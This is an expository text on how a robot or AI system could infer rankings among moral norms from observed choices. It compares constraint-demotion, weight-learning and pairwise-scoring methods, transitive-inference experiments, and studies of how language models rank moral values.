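Ordinary bookkeeping also settles moral priorities as arbitrarily as alphabetical order would, without the programmer intending it. Eisner (2000), in *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory*, describes a fast version of the sort that keeps a list of available items and always takes the first one. Suppose the engineer entered the norms as H, T, P, O, D, and newly available norms join the back of the list. The result is HPTDO. T ranks above D only because the carer lied about the car keys before he broke down the bathroom door. If new norms join the front of the list instead, the result is HDTPO.

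### Recursive Constraint Demotion

A program can avoid some arbitrary choices by placing all available norms at once as a tied group. Recursive Constraint Demotion, which Bruce Tesar and Paul Smolensky developed, builds its tied rankings this way. In the robot's case, the top group contains H and P, which never lost a conflict. The next contains T and D, which lost only to H, and the last contains O.

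This leaves H tied with P and T tied with D, but ranks the other three open pairs: P over T, P over D and D over O. The four scenes support none of these rankings. The method puts every norm as high as the observations allow, so P is in the top group only because the robot never saw it lose. A norm that the robot had never seen in any conflict, such as keeping the radio quiet, would join H and P at the top, above telling the truth.

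One could equally well build the groups from the bottom, starting with the norms that never won. O and D would then share the lowest group, T and P the middle one, and H would be alone at the top. H would now rank above P, so what happens to the grandson's secret depends on whether the program starts from the top or the bottom.

Tesar and Smolensky (2000), in *Learnability in Optimality Theory*, have a good reason for moving constraints down rather than up. If an observation shows that T or D outranks P, P has to go below one of them, but it isn't clear which one to raise. This reason doesn't apply when each conflict involves only two norms, as in the robot's four scenes.

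Tesar and Smolensky also describe a version that starts from an existing ranking and revises it. Whenever an observation contradicts the ranking, the program moves the losing norm to just below the winner. They prove that this works from any starting point and needs at most $N(N-1)$ corrections for $N$ constraints, or 20 for five norms. But any part of the starting order that no observation disturbs remains. If the robot starts with PHTDO, the four scenes require no corrections. If it starts with HTDOP, the only correction moves O below P, which gives HTDPO. Both rankings fit everything the carer did, but P comes first in one and fourth in the other.

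Boersma (2008), in *Some Correct Error-driven Versions of the Constraint Demotion Algorithm*, points out that breaking the ties within groups doesn't produce every ranking that fits. For the robot, it produces four of the eleven. He adds that "this is not important", because the goal is to find at least one ranking that generates the observed language. That goal is sensible for reproducing what a learner has already heard, but the seven missing rankings matter for the robot because it needs its ranking for dilemmas that haven't happened yet.

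The ties also cause trouble. Tesar and Smolensky add up the violations within each group and, if the totals are equal, let lower groups decide. Suppose the grandmother has ordered the robot not to interrupt her while she gets the ladder out. Telling her would violate P and O, and staying silent would violate H. H and P are tied, so the choice between preventing an injury and keeping a confidence depends on obedience, the robot's lowest norm, and the robot stays silent.

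Boersma prefers to treat a tie as a set of possible rankings, one of which the learner picks at random each time. The robot would then tell the grandmother about half the time. His reason is that adding up violations can stop a learner from learning if it revises its ranking only after a wrong prediction. In the case of the letter about the job abroad, the carer had to violate either P or both T and D. If all three norms start out tied, telling the user counts as one violation, and lying and shredding count as two. The learner correctly predicts that the carer will tell her, so it leaves the norms tied. If it later breaks the tie at random, it will rank P highest a third of the time and so get the case it observed wrong.

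### Weights learned from behaviour

Weights look more informative than a ranking because they also indicate how much more one norm matters than another. Kasenberg and Scheutz find them by comparing two descriptions of behaviour. One records which actions the demonstrator took in each situation, and treats all of these as equally likely. The other gives the probability that an agent with weights $w$ would take action $a$:

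$$\Pr[a] \propto \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_i w_i V_i(a)\Big)$$

Here $V_i(a)$ is the expected violation of norm $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its best plan. The agent prefers actions with a low total cost, and a larger $\beta$ makes it choose other actions less often.

The program measures the mismatch between the two descriptions by their relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It adds this up over the situations that the demonstrator reached, counting later ones slightly less. It then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the total. For a single situation the step is

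$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\beta\,(\hat{V}_i - V_i)$$

where $V_i$ is the average violation of norm $i$ that follows from the demonstrator's actions, $\hat{V}_i$ is the average that the current weights predict, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A norm's weight therefore rises if the demonstrator violated it less than predicted. After each step, the program shifts all the weights by the same amount so that they add up to one, and sets any that would be negative to zero.

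Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this in a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. One norm requires it to be in the top-left cell at all times, and the other forbids it from entering the cell in between. Its moves go astray 20% of the time. If the second norm has less than about 1.82 times the weight of the first, the best route goes straight through the forbidden cell. At higher ratios, the best route is a detour through the centre, and at still higher ratios it is a longer detour along the right-hand side. Above a ratio of 14, the agent stops trying to reach the top-left cell. The learner saw ten episodes of ten steps for each kind of behaviour. Its list of norms also included two decoys, the opposites of the real norms.

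| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Learned weights | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | yes |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | yes |
| 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | yes |
| 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | not in every cell |

In the first row, the learner even found the right action for a cell that the demonstrator never visited. This is the main advantage of learning norms instead of copying actions. But the learner made one norm twice as heavy as the other, while the demonstrator gave them equal weight. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would have produced the same route. The demonstrations show only that the ratio is below 1.82, not which norm is heavier, although the two conflict in every episode.

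The difference could change which norm an agent violates in other situations. Suppose an agent has to violate the first norm for two time steps or the second for three. If we ignore the small discount for later steps, the true weights give penalties of 1 and 1.5, so the demonstrator would violate the first norm. The learned weights give 1.34 and 1.00, so the learner would violate the second.

In the last row, the learner gave a weight of 0.066 to the decoy norm of keeping out of the good cell, which the demonstrator didn't hold. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect their choice of $\beta$ caused this. They didn't expect to recover the exact weights, and they note that more varied demonstrations bring the learner closer to them.

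### The weight of a norm that was never tested

Suppose a norm was never at stake in any situation the demonstrator reached, because all the available actions violated it equally or not at all. Then $\hat{V}_i$ equals $V_i$ whatever the weights are, so the step for that norm is zero. Its weight can still change when the program shifts all the weights to make them add up to one, but that shift depends on the other norms. The norm's final weight therefore comes from its starting weight, which Kasenberg and Scheutz don't report, and from those shifts.

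A norm may also apply when there is no reason to break it. The carer, for example, could lie whenever someone asks the time, but he has no reason to. If he were sure to take the best action, his honesty would be compatible with any set of weights. But the formula gives every action some probability, so it predicts an occasional lie. Because he lies less than predicted, the weight of T rises without any conflict. With $\beta = 5$ and a weight of 0.2, the predicted chance of a lie that lasts one time step is 27%, so every question about the time would raise the weight noticeably. People's most frequently tested norms would then look like their most important ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz used $\beta = 150$, which reduces the chance to about one in ten trillion, so the weight of T would effectively stay at its starting value.

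The four household scenes do contain conflicts, and there the updates rank every open pair. Suppose each scene is a single choice in which either option violates one norm for one time step, and all five weights start at 0.2. The first update raises the weight of each norm that won and lowers the weight of each that lost. H won twice and P won once. T won once and lost once, D lost once, and O lost twice. With the settings from the grid experiment, 10,000 updates give roughly these weights:

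| H | P | T | D | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

This order matches the robot's leanings when it counted all eleven orders equally, but here the order comes from wins minus losses. It also depends on the starting weights. If P had started at 0.3 and the others at 0.175, P would have stayed at about 0.30 while H rose only to about 0.23. The final weights would still reproduce all four of the carer's choices, and the robot would keep the grandson's secret.

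### When weights settle more than a ranking can

Weights can sometimes settle a pair of norms that no chain of rankings settles. Suppose the carer would rather disobey three orders than let the user suffer one minor injury. He would disobey one order to keep a secret, but he would reveal the secret if keeping it meant disobeying two. Writing $w_H$ for the weight of one injury, $w_P$ for one revealed secret and $w_O$ for one disobeyed order, we get

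$$w_H \ge 3w_O > 2w_O \ge w_P$$

An injury outweighs a secret, even though the two have never conflicted. A ranking would contain only H over O and P over O, so it would not determine the order of H and P.

The carer's willingness to reveal a secret to avoid disobeying two orders puts an upper limit on P, and that limit makes the difference. The robot's four scenes give no such limit because they show that P outweighs O but not by how much. The weights of 0.25 and 0.21 therefore don't settle the ranking of H and P in this way.

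The argument also needs a common unit. Disobeying an order must be about equally bad in both comparisons, and disobeying two orders must be twice as bad as disobeying one. Kasenberg and Scheutz use time as their unit, but they admit that the badness of violating a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long the violation lasts. For example, revealing a secret takes a second but can't be undone. A designer who relies on such inferences has to show that the unit makes sense for each norm involved.

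### Scores fitted to choices

If each option violates one norm for one time step, Kasenberg and Scheutz's formula reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item $x$ a score $s_x$, and the probability that $x$ wins against $y$ is

$$\Pr[x > y] = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

A program chooses the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Those scores then predict a winner for every pair of items with unequal scores, including pairs that no one ever compared.

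In 1957 Lester Ford proved when this procedure has a unique answer, apart from adding the same number to every score. The condition is that, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other. The robot's scenes fail this test because H never lost. Raising H's score therefore always improves the fit, so no set of scores is best. Any error-free record of a strict ranking fails for the same reason, since the highest norm never loses.

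Software usually avoids this by penalising large scores. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared scores, H gets 0.63, P 0.29, T 0, D −0.29 and O −0.63. The model predicts that the carer would put H above P 59% of the time, but a different penalty would give a different percentage.

When the carer makes occasional mistakes, the model can rank norms wrongly even if the data satisfy Ford's condition. Suppose his order is PHTOD and he follows it 90% of the time in every conflict. The robot sees each of its four conflicts thousands of times, so the observed odds for each winner are about 9 to 1. In the model, odds of 9 to 1 place the winner one step above the loser. H is one step above T, and T and P are each one step above O, so H is one step above P. The model therefore gives odds of 9 to 1 that the carer puts H before P, when the true odds are 9 to 1 that he puts P before H. With more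 observations of the same four conflicts, this estimate would become more precise but stay wrong.

The error comes from treating win rates as distances on a single scale. That works reasonably well in sport, where a slightly weaker player wins more often than a much weaker one, but it fails for a carer who makes mistakes equally often whichever two norms conflict. The robot could discover the failure by comparing H with P, but it has no data on that comparison.

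Chess players' *Elo ratings*, which Arpad Elo devised, use a version of the same formula. After each game, the winner gains points from the loser, and gains more if the result was unexpected:

$$r_x \leftarrow r_x + K\,(1 - \Pr[x > y])$$

Here $r_x$ is the winner's rating and $K$ is the most it can gain. Suppose all five norms start at 1500 and $K$ is 32. The four scenes, in the order the robot saw them, give H 1531, P 1515, T 1501, D 1485 and O 1468. Now suppose the user three times gave the order to repeat her daughter's secret, and the carer refused each time. P would reach 1542 and overtake H, although the robot would have learned nothing new about how the carer ranks secrets against injuries.

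### Starting from a hand-written order

A designer can also write down a full ranking and let data correct it. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, do this for self-driving cars. They divide 19 driving rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and rank the groups by hand. An algorithm then adjusts the ranking to match human judgments of which of two drives through the same situation was better:

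1. Calculate how often the current ranking agrees with the human judgments.
2. Try swapping each pair of groups and recalculate the agreement.
3. Keep the swap that raises agreement most, and start again. Stop if no swap raises it.

They tested it on 92 traffic situations from an earlier study, using the Bradley–Terry model to combine several people's votes into one preference for each pair of drives. The tests left out progress and comfort because of data limitations. The hand-written ranking of the other five groups agreed with people about 81% of the time. Using a separate ranking for each situation, with safety-critical rules fixed at the top, raised agreement to 86%, the most that reordering the other four groups could achieve. A cautious variant that swaps only neighbouring groups reached 85%. These figures appear to come from the same judgments used to tune the algorithm, so they don't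 show how well the new rankings would predict other judgments.

Some of the changes make sense. In one situation, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The hand-written ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. The algorithm therefore ranked predictable driving above keeping a generous distance.

But the algorithm accepts a swap only if agreement strictly rises. If two neighbouring groups never favour different drives in the data, swapping them changes no verdict, so the algorithm keeps the hand-written order. In the cautious variant, the two groups can never change places, because only a direct swap could reorder them. Tuning each situation separately makes such pairs more likely, since a single situation contains fewer conflicts. Experts' priorities are a better default than alphabetical order, and Chang and colleagues recommend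 the cautious variant when there is reason to trust those priorities. The finished ranking still doesn't distinguish priorities that the data confirmed from those that the data never tested.

The full algorithm can also reverse an open pair as a side effect. Suppose an engineer gives the household robot the order HTODP, which agrees with three of the four scenes but wrongly puts O above P. Swapping O with P gives HTPDO, which agrees with all four. The swap also moves D above O and P above D, and the robot has never seen either pair in conflict. The cautious variant does worse here because no swap of neighbours improves agreement. Swapping O with D or D with P leaves agreement unchanged, and the other two swaps reduce it. The variant therefore stops at once, with a ranking that contradicts one of the carer's choices.

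A scoring formula can rank rules even if the designer deliberately left them unranked. To measure how badly a simulated drive broke the rules, Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules it outranks. The household robot has seen that H outranks three norms and P outranks one. Its partial order doesn't compare H with P, but the formula would give an injury a weight of 8 and a revealed secret a weight of 2.

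### What the planner receives

A learned ranking usually goes to another program that plans the robot's actions, and many of these programs accept only a total order. In Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, an agent learns by trial and error and receives a penalty each time it violates a norm. The designer supplies a total order of the norms, although the framework could support some partial orders, according to a footnote. A program then computes the smallest penalties that make the agent follow this order. In one experiment, Neufeld and colleagues call the order of the two norms irrelevant, but the definition still requires the norms to be ordered.

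The penalties can be a poor guide to priority. In another of their experiments, a travelling merchant must above all reach the market before sunset and, as a second priority, avoid dangerous areas. The only road to the market passes through one dangerous area. The merchant takes this road but avoids a second dangerous area, even though he could have gathered more goods by going through it. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so ranking the norms by penalty would reverse their order.

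A planner can also turn an arbitrary choice into an absolute priority. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) plan a car's movements by minimising a weighted sum of rule violations. With fixed weights, enough small violations can outweigh a large one. They prevent this by shrinking the weights of lower rules, relative to higher ones, as the calculation proceeds, so that in the limit no number of lower-rule violations can outweigh a violation of a higher rule. If the household robot used this method with the alphabetical list, HDPTO, it would betray any number of confidences to avoid scratching a table, because D comes before P in the alphabet.

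The planner can't detect the problem, because a list of five norms looks the same whether the robot saw every adjacent pair in conflict or only its four scenes. Checking the list against the robot's record doesn't help, because all eleven orders that fit it score 100%.

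## What do people and trained models do with a pair they never compared?

A planner given the list HPTDO follows it on every pair of norms, including the five that the robot's observations left undetermined. People and neural networks don't come with such a list, so to find out what they do with a pair they never compared, researchers have to present the pair and record the answer.

Most such experiments test *transitive inference*. A learner practises on neighbours in a hidden order, such as A over B, B over C and C over D, and finds out after each choice whether it was right. Later the learner has to choose between B and D, which have never appeared together. People, pigeons, crows, rats and monkeys can all do this, according to *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The practised pairs connect the whole order, so they determine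 the right answer for every new pair in the test. These experiments therefore can't show what a learner does with a pair whose order the training leaves open, but they show how learners arrive at an answer.

### Comparing positions or following a chain

Accuracy usually rises with the distance between two items, which psychologists call the *symbolic distance effect*. If learners worked out B over D by following a chain, longer chains should cause more mistakes, not fewer. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports the distance effect in a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. It trained only on neighbouring pairs from a list of seven items, yet it beat chance at every distance. It did better on distant pairs, and on pairs that included the first or last item.

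The effect makes sense if a learner gives each item a position on a scale and compares positions, since distant positions are hard to confuse. Russin and colleagues call this the geometric strategy and step-by-step deduction the algebraic strategy. They tested 40 people who had learned the order of seven items from feedback. On those items, accuracy rose with distance. On new items, where the screen showed the order of each neighbouring pair, accuracy fell with distance and people took longer to answer. The same contrast appeared in 15 of 18 language models, whose accuracy rose with distance on familiar facts, such as which country has more people, and fell with distance on the heights of invented people.

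Someone who looks for a chain between the open pair H and P finds none, but someone who compares their positions gets an answer as easily as for any other pair, because both items always have a position. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a broken chain, because the premises on the screen always connected the new items.

Earlier knowledge can also override a chain of premises. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on problems in which one order was very common, then gave them premises that reversed it. When the transformers answered without intermediate steps, they mostly followed the common order on every pair except neighbours. They followed the premises only after enough reasoning steps, and distant pairs needed more steps. A language model that reads a carer's record could make the same mistake. If its training text mostly puts safety above privacy, it might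 do the same in a quick answer, even where the record shows that privacy comes first.

### What a simple network would do about the ladder

Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, analysed mathematically how a learning system comes to answer pairs it never saw. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, restate the result and extend it to lists with an exception. They study kernel ridge regression, a simple model of how neural networks learn, which looks for small weights that reproduce the training answers. If $x$ and $y$ never appeared together in training, the model's output is

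$$f(x,y) = r_x - r_y$$

where $r_x$ is a rank that the model has learned for $x$, and a positive output means that $x$ comes first. For a pair that did appear in training, the model adds a term for that particular pair, which lets it memorise the answer. Nobody programs the ranks in. They emerge because each item has its own weights, and the model reuses these whenever the item appears.

Cheng and Lippl prove this for lists of neighbours, but the reasoning works for any set of training pairs, because the term for a particular pair stays at zero until the model trains on that pair. So we can calculate what the model would learn from the robot's four conflicts. One further number matters, the extent to which the network treats a pair as a single unit instead of two separate items. It runs from 0 to 1, and Cheng and Lippl put it at about 0.15 for one common type of network. If the model fits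 all four conflicts exactly, with the smallest possible weights, it learns these ranks:

| H | P | T | D | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.78 |

The network's output for H against P is 0.62, so it would reveal the grandson's secret. A norm's rank rises with each conflict it wins and falls with each one it loses, and conflicts that the ranks alone fit poorly count for more. H won two conflicts and P won one.

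This is the same order that the robot got by counting the eleven fitting orders and by learning weights. All three methods rank H higher for beating T and D, so the matching results aren't evidence about the carer. If his real order were PHTOD, the robot would have seen the same four scenes and all three methods would still put H first. The methods do differ on a norm that never appeared in a conflict. It would get a rank of 0 here, level with telling the truth, whereas Recursive Constraint Demotion would place it at the top.

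The size of the output does not, in general, show whether the observations settle a pair. The output for H over O, which the robot never observed but can infer, is 1.56, much larger than the 0.62 for H over P. But for the robot that learned ten norms in a home and ten in a hospital, the network would learn the same ten ranks for both lists, each centred on zero. Its output for the first home norm against the last hospital norm, which the observations leave open, would therefore be exactly the same as for the first home norm against the last home norm, which they settle.

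Exceptions make the ranks less reliable. Cheng and Lippl add one comparison in which a lower item beats a higher one, which turns part of the list into a circle. The model can memorise the exception, but the ranks inside the circle then typically run backwards, and with some settings the model also gets pairs on opposite sides of the circle wrong. Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned pretrained language models on ordered relations of this kind. These models mostly generalised by the transitive rule but made the kind of systematic mistakes the theory predicts. So if the robot misread one scene, a network trained on its record might answer several other pairs wrongly.

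### Two lists with no link

One laboratory experiment closely resembles the case of the robot with a home list and a hospital list. Researchers taught 34 adults to rank twelve unfamiliar objects by "brispiness", a made-up property. The objects came in two lists of six, and people practised only on neighbours within each list. In the test, objects appeared one at a time, and people pressed a button to say whether each was more or less brispy than the one before. They got no feedback on individual answers. Within a list, they were right on 86% of the practised pairs and 97% of the new ones.

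Nothing had linked the two lists, so the order of all 36 pairs across them was undetermined. People still answered systematically, by matching positions. For example, they tended to put the third object on one list above the fourth on the other. Their answers agreed with perfect matching 76% of the time when the positions were one place apart, and 92% when they were further apart. A neural network trained on the same pairs made almost identical choices.

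People were slowest when the two objects held the same position on their lists, and they sped up as the positions moved apart. They quickly compared the first object on one list with the last on the other, even though they had no more evidence about that pair than about two objects in the same position.

Comparing objects by their positions on their own lists is a reasonable way to guess, but here it did no better than chance. If every way of merging the two lists were equally likely, the third object on one would outrank the fourth on the other 72% of the time. In this case, the researchers had secretly placed every object on one list above every object on the other. Comparing positions gives a definite answer for 30 of the 36 pairs, and 15 of those answers were wrong.

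Norms from different settings may well be related like this. If every hospital norm matters more than any household norm, a robot that matched positions would still put the fifth household norm above the sixth hospital one. People might be readier to guess in the experiment than in a moral dilemma, because little depended on any one answer and the buttons offered only "more" and "less". They could also reasonably assume that brispiness had a right answer, whereas a carer may not rank P and H at all.

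The researchers then taught people, in 20 trials, that the last object on one list was brispier than the first object on the other, which settles all 36 pairs by transitivity. On average, people now ranked most of the brispier list above the other. The less accurate half of the group largely kept matching objects by their list positions, although they remembered the new comparison, seemingly as an exception.

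The neural network did the same after ordinary training, even with much more practice on the linking pair. It joined the lists only after the researchers modified it to store how certain each relation was and to move an object's related objects along with it. The stored certainties resemble the robot's table of settled and open pairs, but the researchers used them to protect what the network had learned, not to decide when it should withhold an answer. A robot with a table can join the lists easily, because one observation of the lowest home norm beating the highest hospital norm fills in all 100 entries across the lists. Animals can also join lists after learning the linking pair, according to *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*.

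### An item with a long record of wins

People can also favour an item because it has won often. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) first showed people and monkeys a single pair, F and G, repeatedly, with F always the right choice. They then taught them the full list, from A down to G, in which F is second to last. When F first appeared beside an unfamiliar item, people tended to choose F, though they quickly unlearned this. A household robot with Elo ratings would make a similar mistake if the user repeated the same order so often that P overtook H.

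The monkeys learned to expect the unfamiliar item to beat F. The people were new to the task, but each monkey had completed many sessions, so it had evidence about the new items from earlier lists, though none from the current one. A robot could gain from experience in the same way. If it had worked in fifty households and almost every carer put preventing injury above keeping secrets, it would have evidence about H and P, provided that the new carer resembled the others.

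Some learning models keep track of alternative orderings. Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera (2019), in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, describe one that holds 10,000 possible orderings and gives more weight to those that predict the feedback well. Heavily weighted orderings could rank an open pair differently, so the model has the information needed to recognise a gap. However, it combines the orderings into a single probability and then chooses. An observer would see only the choice, which might differ next time. At the opposite extreme, they describe a learner that treats every pair as a separate problem. It never extrapolates, but it has to guess even when a chain settles the answer.

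### Do language models have a moral ranking?

Language models have learned from so much text that nobody can say which norms they never saw in conflict, but researchers can still test whether a model's choices form a ranking. Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, using the seven moral principles from the study of 28 people described earlier. Each question gave two one-sentence scenes, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse, and asked which was morally worse.

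Wasson and colleagues took the scenes from an existing collection, in which people had rated how wrong each one was, and sorted them into six levels, from the most severe violations to the mildest. At each level they paired every principle with every other, which gives 21 pairs, and presented each pair twice, once with the scenes in each order. That makes 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. A language model gives a probability to every word or symbol that could come next, so they read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" instead of waiting for the model to write an answer.

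| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, at least 50% on every pair | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| One ranking, at least 90% on every pair | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| A mixture of several transitive rankings | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The models passed the first test in 60% of sets, far more often than chance would produce, because random choices among seven principles are almost never transitive. But most of these rankings were weak. DeepSeek passed the first test in 9 of its 12 sets and the second in none. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first in 10 and the second in 6. The mixture of rankings, which best explained people's choices, did poorly for the models. But this test is harsher for a model than for a person, because researchers estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers and must allow for error, while a model's probabilities are exact and can fail by a small margin.

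The results for reversed scenes are worse. The two orders of presentation were compared at six severity levels for each of five models, for a total of 30 comparisons. In 26 (87%), swapping the scenes changed the ranking or the places where it broke down. At Grok's fourth level, physically harming someone went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

A model can produce a perfectly transitive ranking just by favouring the option in one position. Suppose each question listed its two principles in alphabetical order and the model always chose the first. Its choices would rank the principles alphabetically, and swapping the order in every question would reverse the ranking. Transitivity alone is therefore weak evidence that a model weighs one principle against another.

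Averaging hid all of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models each produced a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. These four rankings were nearly the same and resembled most people's. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of that model's 12 sets. The top and bottom places may also reflect the scenes more than the principles, because people had rated the scenes of physical harm as more serious than those of disloyalty at every level.

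All five models answered without reasoning first. The transformers that Russin and colleagues trained needed intermediate steps before they followed unfamiliar premises, and a language model might also have a steadier ranking if it reasoned before answering. Wasson and colleagues leave that question open.

### Pairs that the tests leave out

A set of test questions can also leave out some pairs. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas between ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The dilemmas cover 12 of the 45 possible pairs, because Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs that the theory treats as opposed.

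The 12 pairs fall into two clusters, and no dilemma links a value in one to a value in the other. The first cluster sets power and achievement against concern for people close by or for everyone. The second sets independence, excitement and pleasure against security, conformity and tradition. Even if a model answered every question consistently, chaining its answers together could settle at most nine of the 33 missing pairs. The other 24 pairs, which cross the clusters, would stay open. They include security against the welfare of all people, a common conflict in politics.

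Zhang and colleagues score how strongly each answer expresses a value, though they don't claim to derive a full ranking from the dilemmas. Their main finding is that the scores change with the situation. In concrete dilemmas, all ten models gave more priority to tradition and to the welfare of people close by than they did in a general questionnaire, and nine gave less to conformity. Assigned roles also had a large effect. Each model was asked to argue for a value, against it, or neither. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the model argued for the value, lowest when it argued against it, and in between when it had no role. A robot playing a loyal confidant might rank P and H differently from one playing a nurse.

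Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, asked models about conflicts between values in software, and their questions have a similar gap. They used five trade-offs:

- performance and privacy
- fairness and privacy
- fairness and performance
- autonomy and safety
- transparency and safety

The six values here also form two clusters. Nine of the 15 possible pairs have one value in each cluster, so no answers to the five questions could settle them. Yamani and colleagues then asked eight of the models to prioritize a list of software requirements that involved all six values. A model had to rank privacy against safety, for example, although no trade-off connected them, so its trade-off answers could not support or contradict that part of the list.

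The models' stated priorities often differed from the ones they applied to the requirements. The stated priorities also depended on the question. When asked to pick the five most important values in general, the eight models included fairness in 99% of runs and left out performance. When they rated values for particular uses, such as medicine or banking, performance came first.

Uneven coverage can be a problem even when every pair of values appears. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, tested nine models on 3,302 stories, each with five dilemmas of increasing severity. Language models labelled the value behind each of the 33,020 options. Of these, 12,489 expressed care for others and 1,115 expressed sanctity. If values were paired roughly at random, only about 80 of the 16,510 dilemmas set sanctity against authority.

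Wu and colleagues score a value by how often a model chose it when it was an option, so the score depends on which other values it was paired with. If authority was mostly paired with loyalty, which the models tended to reject, it would score well even if the models chose every other value over it. For most models, the scores put the values in the same order at every stage, with care first and loyalty last, although the size of the scores changed as the stories got worse. Gemini's score for fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Wu and colleagues also report circular preferences between values. Such circles can exist alongside a stable order of average scores, as they did alongside Wasson and colleagues' averages.

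### Answers without a "don't know"

When the evidence doesn't settle a comparison, the useful response would be to say so, but few of these experiments allowed it. The people who judged brispiness had only two buttons. Wasson and colleagues told the models to reply with only a number, and in every model "1" and "2" together received at least 98% of the probability on average. Gemini sometimes gave a little probability to words such as "both" or "neither", but never more than 0.074%. The models were following the instruction, so these figures don't show how often they would have declined to choose if they could.

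A probability near 50% can mean either that a model doesn't know which of two norms takes priority or that it has compared them and finds them evenly matched. Unfounded confidence is more dangerous than this ambiguity. A model may give 95% to one option because of the order of the scenes, or because one norm won many unrelated conflicts, and this looks the same as 95% based on evidence about the pair.

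None of these studies trained a model on some conflicts between norms, withheld others, and then tested it on those. Cheng and Lippl's further training of language models comes closest in method, but they tested relations in an ordered list and had an expected answer for each new pair they scored. An experiment on norms could use the robot's four conflicts, retold in hundreds of scenes. The researchers would train many copies of a model, each from different starting weights, and test them on all ten pairs. The copies should agree that H outranks O, which follows by transitivity, but they may disagree on H and P, which the four conflicts leave undetermined.

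If the copies agreed on H and P, the agreement could come from leanings about injuries and secrets that the model acquired in pretraining. The researchers could first run the test with invented rules that have no moral content, to show how the training method handles a pair that never conflicted. Repeating the test with the real norms would then show how much the earlier leanings add. Both tests should let the copies answer that the conflicts they saw in training don't determine which norm takes priority.

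## What should a system do when its priorities leave a dilemma open?

The carer has retired, and the user's daughter has told the robot in confidence that she is moving abroad. Her brother now asks the robot whether this is true. Saying yes would break her confidence, and saying no would be a lie. Refusing to answer would also break her confidence, because he will guess. The robot's table lists the order of T and P as open. Of the eleven fitting orders, seven put P higher, which favours the lie, and four put T higher, which favours the truth.

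A robot with a complete ranking would answer immediately, but one that detects that the two norms are unranked needs another way to decide. Engineers, logicians and legal theorists have proposed several, and they lead to different answers.

### Leaving rules unranked

Self-driving cars often can't obey every rule at once. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed *rulebooks* for such situations in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and the company nuTonomy used them in its cars. A rule scores how badly each outcome violates a requirement, with zero for full compliance. For example, a rule against hitting people can score outcomes by the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

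A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation that may leave two rules unranked or give them equal rank. An outcome $x$ is at least as good as an outcome $y$ if

$$\text{whenever } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some rule } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Whenever $x$ violates a rule more than $y$ does, $x$ must violate some higher-ranked rule less. If the rules are totally ordered, this is lexicographic choice.

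In one of their examples, there is an obstacle in the car's lane and the car can take four paths:

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Passes too close | Crosses the lane line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no | shortest |
| b | no | yes | no | second shortest |
| c | no | no | yes | second longest |
| d | no | no | yes | longest |

Avoiding blockage has the highest priority and keeping the path short has the lowest. Clearance from obstacles and lane-keeping come in between, and neither is ranked above the other. Paths b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise the same. But b is incomparable with both c and d, since b passes too close to an obstacle and the other two cross the lane line.

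The car's manoeuvre depends on how lane-keeping and clearance are ranked against each other. If lane-keeping ranks higher, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past the obstacle. If clearance ranks higher, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the line. The partial order is still useful because it rules out a and d before the two norms are ranked.

Censi and colleagues see gaps as an advantage because they leave developers free to choose details "that we do not care about". The robot's gaps are different because the carer may care a great deal whether truth or confidentiality comes first, and the robot lacks information about his view.

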